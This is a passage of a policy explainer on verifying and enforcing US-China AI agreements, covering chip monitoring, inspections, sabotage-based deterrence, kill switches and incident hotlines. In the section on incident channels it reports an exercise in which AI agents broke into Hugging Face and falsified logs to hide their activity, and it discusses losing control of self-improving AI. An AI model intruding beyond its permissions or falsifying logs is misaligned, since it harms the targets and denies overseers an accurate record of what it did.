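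| **4. Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations through protected channels | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| **5. Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| **6. National intelligence** | Each state spies on the other | Needs no cooperation | Hard to show to third parties, and it may miss things | Already in use |

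Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

The paper describes weaknesses in chip security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Chip companies also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after they have sold the chip. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Much of the research on network taps and sensors is meant to avoid this expense by leaving the AI chips unchanged and adding separate, simpler devices that both sides can take apart.

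Layers 4 to 6 are the easiest to set up, but they may all fail if a government can frighten a project's staff into silence. This would weaken the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and make spies harder to recruit. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rely on personnel checks alone, but see them as a useful addition.

The six layers would not be enough to verify the draft agreement on superintelligence. The RAND paper covers only "large-scale" computing, which it defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months could do about four times as much computing as the draft allows. The paper also warns that small violations can be hard to tell from ordinary error with methods based on sampling and measurement.

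### How long would it take to build?

Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify different kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge** | Information about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Share resources** | AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
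| **Pool resources** | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| **Prepare for emergencies** | Detecting and responding to a crisis in a data centre | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate data centres** | Limits on training or deployment | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI weapons** | Rules on how a weapon's software behaves | Very limited | Limited |

They reached these judgements after making the problem deliberately hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of speed, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. Weapons came out worst because they move around and their owners can't let a rival study their software.

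The conclusion that a rival could check data centres depends on two possible designs. One uses the Confidential Computing features that some AI chips already have. The other puts new devices in the network, but according to the paper, its difficulty, cost and timing remain largely unknown. Both designs need the neutral data centre and inspectors who check the hardware and keep watching it.

The time estimates vary partly because they cover different things:

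| What has to be built | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Devices outside the chips** | Perhaps only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install (Harack and colleagues) |
| **A secure processor that watches each AI chip** | Less than two years to design and test one version, then time to add it to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| **New security features inside chips** | Several years before they make up a meaningful share of the world's chips (Harack and colleagues) |
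| **Chip features that can withstand covert tampering by a state** | Two to five years of development, then one or two years to adapt chips that inspectors already track (Scher and colleagues) |
| **A full system for regulating data centres** | A few years, if major governments make a serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The figure of several months is the hardest to believe, at least for devices that must protect secrets from a foreign intelligence service. A company might build a working power meter or network tap in that time, but each government would then want to take copies apart and attack them. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them.

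The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In the pilot, Confidential Computing kept the material used in safety tests private. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) mentions recent work that measured how much information leaked in six narrow verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. Neither result shows that a complete system would survive an attack by a state.

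### What would get past the checks?

Better algorithms are the most predictable problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which put the likely range at roughly 1.8 to 5.3. At a factor of three, 16 chips could take about two months, three years from now, to match a model that takes them five years to train today. They would need about ten months at the low end of the range and only 12 days at the high end. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

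The coalition could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, its technical director could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The limits on computing power would also have to fall, eventually so low that inspectors would have to look for gaming computers.

To avoid this, the draft would also restrict research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, better AI chips, and methods of training across scattered sites. Verification would rely on knowing who the researchers are. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. If many well-known researchers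 left to join a large secret project, their absence would be hard to hide. But the authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing.

The RAND paper, by contrast, argues that no agreement is likely to stop people indefinitely from reaching a given level of AI capability, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. Verification would instead give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. Scher and colleagues answer that some dangers, such as engineered diseases, may be much easier to cause than to defend against. If they are right, a temporary delay is worth much less. Only a ban on research could make the delay last, and that ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify.

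AI systems that do research themselves would make this harder still. An AI system can't defect or feel guilty, and a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. The project would still need chips, so its work would show up in the accounts of a declared data centre, but as inference, which the draft allows. To tell forbidden research from ordinary programming, a verifier would have to examine what users ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than their draft, which is one reason they want to stop training before AI can automate much of its own development. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter, but AI has improved a great deal since.

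Inference also weakens a limit on training. Some models solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer, so a developer can get better results from a permitted model without another training run. Daley therefore treats the size of a training run as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a permanent measure of what an AI system can do.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, a register of chips can't get them back. Developers have already published the weights of many models above the draft's limit. Its authors accept that people will keep using these models, so they restrict only further training. For models that are still secret, Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding the weights so that they never leave one data centre, and watching that data centre closely. This might work for a new model that inspectors had watched from the beginning, but it can't prove that nobody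 copied an older one before the inspectors arrived.

### Can inspectors make up for missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the best technical methods don't exist yet, but argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could count chips by hand, install cameras to make sure the chips aren't moved, and check that the cables are too slow for training. They could start almost immediately if governments let them in.

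Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, doubts that access is so easy to get. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting what they build. He draws three warnings about it from the history of arms control.

Inspections can reveal secrets as well as violations, as Coe and Vaynman described. A single data centre may serve customers, an intelligence agency and a military programme. An inspector who measures its chips and connections also learns how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

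Daley also warns that better monitoring technology does not necessarily solve this. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, keep all of it, and analyse it again a few years later with better AI. A government therefore has to guess what future AI could work out from the information it reveals now.

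The third warning is about politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't settle the right number, because it depended on how much risk each government would accept. American opponents of the ban also pointed out, correctly, that an explosion in a large underground cavity would be harder to detect, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement will always be able to describe another way to hide a training run.

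Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the rival less sure that it is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Daley does not show that this has happened with AI, and it did not always happen with nuclear weapons, since both superpowers eventually accepted inspectors at their missile bases. But those inspectors were counting missiles, and a missile's serial number reveals much less than a record of what a data centre has computed.

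The two positions are easier to reconcile for counting chips than for checking what they are used for. An inspector who watches finished chips leave a factory, or counts racks in a commercial data centre, learns little that would help in a war, so access can replace technology quite well. To find out what the chips are doing, an inspector without the right technology would have to look at the code and data, which the owner most wants to protect. Daley's first warning would then apply to giving inspectors more access.

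Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the chips with less risk to other secrets. Daley also wants rivals to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so that each side knows what a device detects and what secrets it could reveal. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban through an international group that worked for two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

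The draft agreement's cruder option is to switch off chips that nobody can check safely. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without using new technology or learning anything about its software, but the owner loses the use of the chips. A company might accept that loss in return for compensation, but an army that relied on the chips probably would not. The draft allows sensitive sites to use more automated checks and have fewer foreign visitors, but those checks again require technology that both sides trust.

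## What would follow a breach of an AI agreement?

A threat to resume the AI race deters a cheater only if the other side can still catch up. If the first country to build a very powerful AI system could use it to stay ahead for good, resuming the race would come too late.

### Could a short lead last?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rapid advance in AI could end the mutual vulnerability that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google and Wang the founder of an AI data company. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system running at once, each doing research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The resulting system might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and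 mobile missiles, or make missile defence reliable.

Suppose a cheater finishes a forbidden training run six months before its rival can match it. At the normal pace of research, the cheater is six months ahead. If the new model speeds up research tenfold, the cheater makes five years' worth of progress in those six months.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several reasons for doubt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In his chapter, James Fearon, who also wrote the 1998 bargaining model, argues that AGI would not let its owner safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks and bombers at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys or hide weapons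 in new places. Economic growth would not help the attacker much either, since North Korea deters invasion with a tiny economy. An AI system's design for a better drone is no use until people have built the factories and trained the soldiers.

In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They add that a government with a brief lead would hesitate to gamble on it, because it would not know how big the lead was or how long it would last. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

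These arguments work best against the fear of sudden conquest. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize disputed territory or disable an unprepared rival's military communications, and his countermeasures take time to build. A six-month gap in 2025 is also weak evidence of how large the gap will be once AI has begun to automate research.

If a breach set off a race, the winner might not be able to control the AI it had built. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if a state let AI improve itself at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". If they are right, racing in response to a breach makes things worse. If each project has an independent 10% chance of losing control, two projects have a 19% chance that at least one does.

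These beliefs call for different agreements:

| If a government believes that | The agreement has to |
|---|---|
| **A short lead could last** | Detect preparations and stop a run before it finishes |
| **Rivals will catch up** | Detect a breach within months and leave the injured side able to resume |
| **The main danger is losing control** | Stop the forbidden run without starting another |

### Resuming, sanctioning or switching off

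A country that already uses its chips for lawful work could respond to a breach by starting its own training run within days or weeks, though the run itself might take months. The threat to do this is most credible from a government that thinks it can still catch up, and less credible from one that thinks the race could kill everyone, because carrying it out would put its own people in more danger. A ban on AI research would weaken the threat further, since the best research teams would have broken up.

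The chips that would let a country resume AI development after a breach also make cheating possible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that their draft agreement on superintelligence leaves too little time to stop a breakout, because it allows monitored chips to keep running. If governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

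A government can announce broad sanctions in a day, but they take months or years to hurt, and they also hurt the country that imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. About a month later both agreed to cut them by 115 percentage points. Freezing the assets of the people behind a forbidden project is cheaper and easier to keep up, but it is unlikely to stop a project that their government considers vital.

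The quickest peaceful response would be a shutdown that both sides had built into their chips in advance. Scher and colleagues describe ways to do this but leave them out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's large groups of chips. Alternatively, chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. If a licence lasted 30 days, a four-month training run would stop within a month of a refusal to renew it.

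But each government would have to trust the other not to switch off its chips during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. The locks would also have to withstand tampering by a state's own engineers, which current chip security probably cannot do, and they would not affect chips that inspectors had never found. Placing data centres in a third country, which could seize them after a breach, would avoid some of the technical problems, but neither great power is likely to keep its most important computers there.

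Sabotage and force do not depend on equipment that the cheater has agreed to install. A cyberattack can corrupt a training run in hours, although spies may need months to prepare it, and a missile can destroy a data centre in minutes. But either attack could lead the other side to retaliate.

### How much leverage do chips give?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. The US government blocked one, the H20, in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. By January 2026 American officials were considering applications case by case but still barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips. The Chinese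 government had discouraged Chinese companies from relying on American chips.

A supply cut does little to limit a breakout because it does not affect chips already in use. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, adds 500,000 a year and imports half of the new ones. If its suppliers stop selling, after two years it has 1.5 million chips instead of 2 million, a loss of 25%. If it made 90% of its new chips at home, the loss would be only 5%.

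China is trying to change that. The Chinese company SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei, but it has to use older machines, which raise costs and produce more defective chips. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of their own by 2025, though it had not yet made working chips.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that Western control over such chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this figure, so it deserves some caution. They also concede that people get around the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters reviewed tender documents and found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying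 to rent restricted chips through cloud services.

A government also cannot punish a breach by withholding chips that it already refuses to sell. If an agreement let China buy some chips, the United States could threaten to stop those sales, but the chips would also make China better able to break out. China could not make a matching threat with its own chips if the United States cheated. Its nearest equivalent is its control of rare earths, metals that many magnets and electronic parts require. China announced sweeping export limits on them in October 2025, and weeks later each government suspended some of its recent restrictions for a year.

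### Disputes, force and withdrawal in the draft agreement

Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, an accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

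Forceful responses to a breach include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Any member may use them if it has credible evidence that a state or group is violating the limits in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come first, except in an emergency. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

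If a finding of violation needs both American and Chinese votes, as a challenge inspection does, each country could block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority. The United States and China would probably find that version harder to accept. In both versions a member can attack without the Council's permission, so blocking a finding may only lead the accuser to act alone.

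The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. A nuclear power whose data centres have just been bombed is unlikely to wait for a review, and a country outside the agreement has made no such promise. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter refers to cases in which an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first.

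A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it remains subject to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. On paper, this addresses the danger of a country leaving and immediately starting a forbidden run. Because the restrictions still apply to a country after it leaves the organisation, the draft is closer to political unification than most arms treaties are. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A great power determined to leave would be even less likely to hand over its chips.

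### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals can restrain one another without a signed agreement. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under it, any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps first by covertly sabotaging training runs and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They think the AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

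They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by telling one another how they would respond to particular actions, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside. They reject a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because states will break a treaty that has neither verification nor a threat of force behind it. The second objection applies less well to the draft agreement, which has both.

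The two proposals differ most in what would trigger an attack. The draft sets written limits, and inspectors gather evidence on whether states keep to them. Under the deterrence proposal, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become a bid for dominance. That proposal is easier to start because no one has to negotiate a limit, but states could more easily misjudge a rival's project. Governments could combine the two, using agreed limits and inspections to show which projects are safe from sabotage.

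### War by mistake

Under nuclear deterrence, a government attacks only if the other side does so first, but deterrence by sabotage may require it to attack in peacetime because of what it thinks a rival's data centre is about to produce. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection on AGI, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not they are true. Even if no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared a rival's system could do so might strike first.

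Even a small yearly risk of a mistaken attack adds up. If each of two rivals receives a convincing false warning once every twenty years on average, and its leaders respond with an attack one time in ten, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over twenty years is about 18%. These figures are invented to illustrate the risk. Leaders would also risk waiting too long after a true warning.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but finds serious problems with it. Sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently, and it could escalate into war. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

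Mueller adds that threats of retaliation may not deter sabotage. A state that expects to hide its part in a cyberattack has less reason to fear punishment. A state losing the race may even welcome an exchange in which both sides lose data centres, because the leader has more to lose. He also thinks the American AI industry is too large and spread out to cripple with a few small physical strikes, so a credible threat against one building may not stop a whole national effort.

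On the historical record, the threat of force is more believable against weaker countries than between great powers. The United States seriously considered disabling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear plants in 2025, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a rival with superintelligence would threaten a state's survival far more than a few Chinese bombs did.

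Scher and colleagues defend writing the threat into a treaty on the grounds that deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules and that the conditions may prevent misuse. The five days for an explanation could help correct a mistake, but not in an emergency, when the draft lets a member act at once and a false warning would do the most damage.

### Would either side keep its word?

Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. In their view, China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to escape the obligations, while American courts hold the United States to its promises. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles,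 which the other powers knew about but did not punish, and with Soviet cheating in the Cold War.

Courts, journalists and private companies do make a secret breach harder to organise in the United States. But a record of breaking trade rules is weak evidence that a country would break an agreement that puts inspectors in its data centres. The Soviet record is also mixed, since Moscow cheated but also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under inspection. If China wants American companies to slow down, it has something to lose from a breach, because those companies would speed up again.

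Dodge and Hochberg are least consistent about chips. They say that computing power is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, but they want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and the chips "already in the wild". Those controls would also require someone to find the chips and check who is using them. Their plan does not need Beijing's permission, but it gives up the access to Chinese sites that an agreement might provide.

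In their Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) make a similar case for keeping the American lead. They think illiberal countries would use American restraint to catch up or overtake, and that states cheat when their security is at stake. They also expect that no government would allow the deep access to models, data and code that monitoring would need. This is a serious objection to rules about how a model behaves, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which inspectors could partly check by counting chips and examining cables. Much of the article concerns broader agreements on values such as fairness, which countries may not even define the same way.

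Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, among technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies that refused could lose government contracts and access to markets. This threat is more believable than a threat of bombing, and members could carry it out fairly quickly. But it would not stop a company from training a dangerous general-purpose model in a civilian data centre.

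The London research institute Chatham House sees a political deadlock in which the United States has no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could do so by domestic law, and China cannot let outsiders examine confidential weights and training methods. It thinks international bodies lack the power and technical staff to enforce an agreement, and that effective rules may come only after a crisis. The deadlock is not complete, because some methods under development would check a model without revealing its weights, and the two governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI. Waiting for a crisis is also reasonable only if governments would still be able to respond to it.

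Chinese officials and analysts have their own doubts about the United States. China's 2019 defence white paper accused Washington of unilateral policies that undermined strategic stability. The American withdrawals from the INF Treaty, Open Skies, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement give them more reason for doubt. Many in China also see the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, and suspect that a freeze on AI would have the same purpose.

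American sceptics fear that an agreement would let China catch up, but Chinese sceptics fear that it would keep China behind. Either could be right, depending on the terms. An equal cap on training runs lets the weaker side catch up to the cap, while a freeze on each country's stock of chips preserves the leader's advantage.

### What could evidence settle?

Researchers can investigate some of these disputes now by measuring how much AI speeds up research, how quickly followers copy a new model and how many good chips China makes. Engineers can build a shutdown lock and let both governments try to break it. Until Beijing and Washington sign a strict agreement, the only evidence of whether either would keep it is their past behaviour.

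Another factual question in dispute in the collection on AGI is how dangerous a race to build it would be. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so a fast and open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing makes companies and governments neglect safety, and that the consequences get worse as AI grows more capable. If Kreps is right, an agreement that slows AI down without good monitoring could increase the risk of war.

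Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control because they think losing to a rival would be worse.

Suppose several officials agree that racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of AI and a 15% chance of leaving the rival dominant, while a treaty would cut the first risk to 3% but raise the second to 25%, because the rival might cheat. An official who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should narrowly prefer the treaty, since it carries a 28% chance of disaster against 30% for racing. One who thinks a dominant rival is twice as bad as losing control should prefer to race. One who thinks losing control is ten times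 as bad, because it could kill everyone, should prefer the treaty. Better inspections could lower the 25%, but the officials could still disagree about which outcome is worse.

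## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and can it be checked?

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than the chip registers and foreign inspectors proposed in draft AI agreements. In 2024 their leaders said people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they promised to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents. After a meeting in Shenzhen that November, the American Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of these commitments limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

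### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese summary included the same point. They signed nothing, so this was a political statement and not a treaty. The United States had already adopted the rule in 2022 and had urged China and Russia to do the same.

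A government would clearly break its promise if it let a computer launch missiles without a human order. It is less clear whether giving a general four minutes to approve a launch recommended by an AI system would also break it. Outsiders could see neither arrangement, because both would consist of software and standing orders in the most secret part of the armed forces. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Most accounts say it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. The American public learned of it only in 1993, and experts still disagree about how automatic it was.

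The statement includes no penalty for cheating, and one may be unnecessary. Leaders normally don't want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, whatever their rival does, so they would gain little by cheating. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which is why Moscow built Perimeter. That fear would grow if AI helped a rival find and strike command posts faster.

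### What do the September texts promise?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese readout reproduced by Geopolitechs, each side explained its views on the risks, and China argued that the United Nations should play a leading role. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

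Donald Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). At a second summit, which ended in Washington on 25 September, they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own text, and neither is a treaty. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

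| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **The dialogue** | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
| **Its subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

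The only difference that could cause trouble is the name used for AI. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to hide an accident could claim that the system involved did not qualify as super intelligence. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

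Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Each government would know at once if the other skipped the talks or never set up the channel, but it might never find out if the other kept quiet about a serious accident. Neither text specifies what would follow in either case.

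On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not say whether the dialogue's November exchange took place or whether the channel is working.

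### What does an incident channel need?

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly meet this need. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give operators of critical networks about an hour to report a serious cyber incident, but they were written for network failures in general.

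Companies may also be slow to understand what has happened. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's report on the incident indicates that the company identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack. If the target had been Chinese, the US government could have spent that week denying American involvement in good faith.

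The two governments would then have to agree on when to call. Triolo suggests they notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. With a low threshold, officials could miss a real emergency among routine reports, but a high one could leave the line unused for so long that nobody trusts it.

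Governments faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. A convention adopted that September requires countries to give notice of any accident that could spread radiation "of radiological safety significance" to another country. That threshold is vague, but the convention also lists the facts to report and requires each country to name a contact. Other countries can check for radiation with their own instruments, but an AI accident inside a company's computers may leave nothing for them to measure.

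The contacts have to understand what they are told. Triolo thinks technical staff could work from the countries' existing AI safety institutes or from new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff need a way to bypass the usual layers of officials.

A message also has to be believable. Suppose American officials find that AI agents from China have broken into a power company, and think there is an 80% chance that it was an accident. Beijing then calls to say that it was. If Beijing would send that message after nine in ten accidents but also after six in ten deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only to 86%. If the message comes with technical logs that Beijing could supply after nine in ten accidents but could convincingly fake after only one in twenty attacks,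 the chance rises to about 99%.

Those logs could also reveal how a company's models work or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could agree beforehand on a short list of facts to share and promise not to use them for prosecutions or new sanctions. This would make companies more willing to report, but each government would give up evidence it might later want.

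### Which crisis channels have lasted?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone", linked a pair of teleprinters, because written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings. The agreement specified the cable route and a backup radio link, and operators tested the line every hour. Both sides used commercially available encryption machines so that neither had to reveal its own ciphers.

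The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading there to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his message with some evidence of its own.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet ships had been playing chicken, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Each navy reported complaints through attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became much less common, and the agreement stayed in force after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.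 But in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

Enforcement at sea was fairly simple. The crew of a threatened ship could see a breach, photograph it and retaliate in kind next time. Both navies had reason to keep the rules because both had sailors at risk. A breach of an AI understanding would usually be much harder to see.

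China and the United States have had a consultation agreement on safety at sea since 1998, but it proved less durable. When China suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also cancelled talks under this agreement, along with two other sets of military talks. The following February the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The September text published by Xinhua includes a promise of a new military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but a memorandum would not by itself ensure that either side takes the other's calls.

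American officials tend to see such contacts as useful to both sides, especially in a crisis. Some Chinese analysts compare them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, because American forces may patrol closer to China if they expect a phone call to settle any accident. Suspending contact also lets Beijing show anger while giving up little.

The same could happen to an AI channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, warns that China may demand concessions for taking part. It argues that the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally exposed to the risk. An autonomous agent loose on the internet might be such a risk, since it could damage either country. The unofficial talks on AI and security that Brookings has long held with Tsinghua University in Beijing offer some encouragement. Brookings (2026) credits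 their survival through tense periods to mutual interest, not trust. But academics can keep meeting without making their governments appear to give in, and officials on a hotline can't.

### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC about another understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his words, and he described the understanding in three ways:

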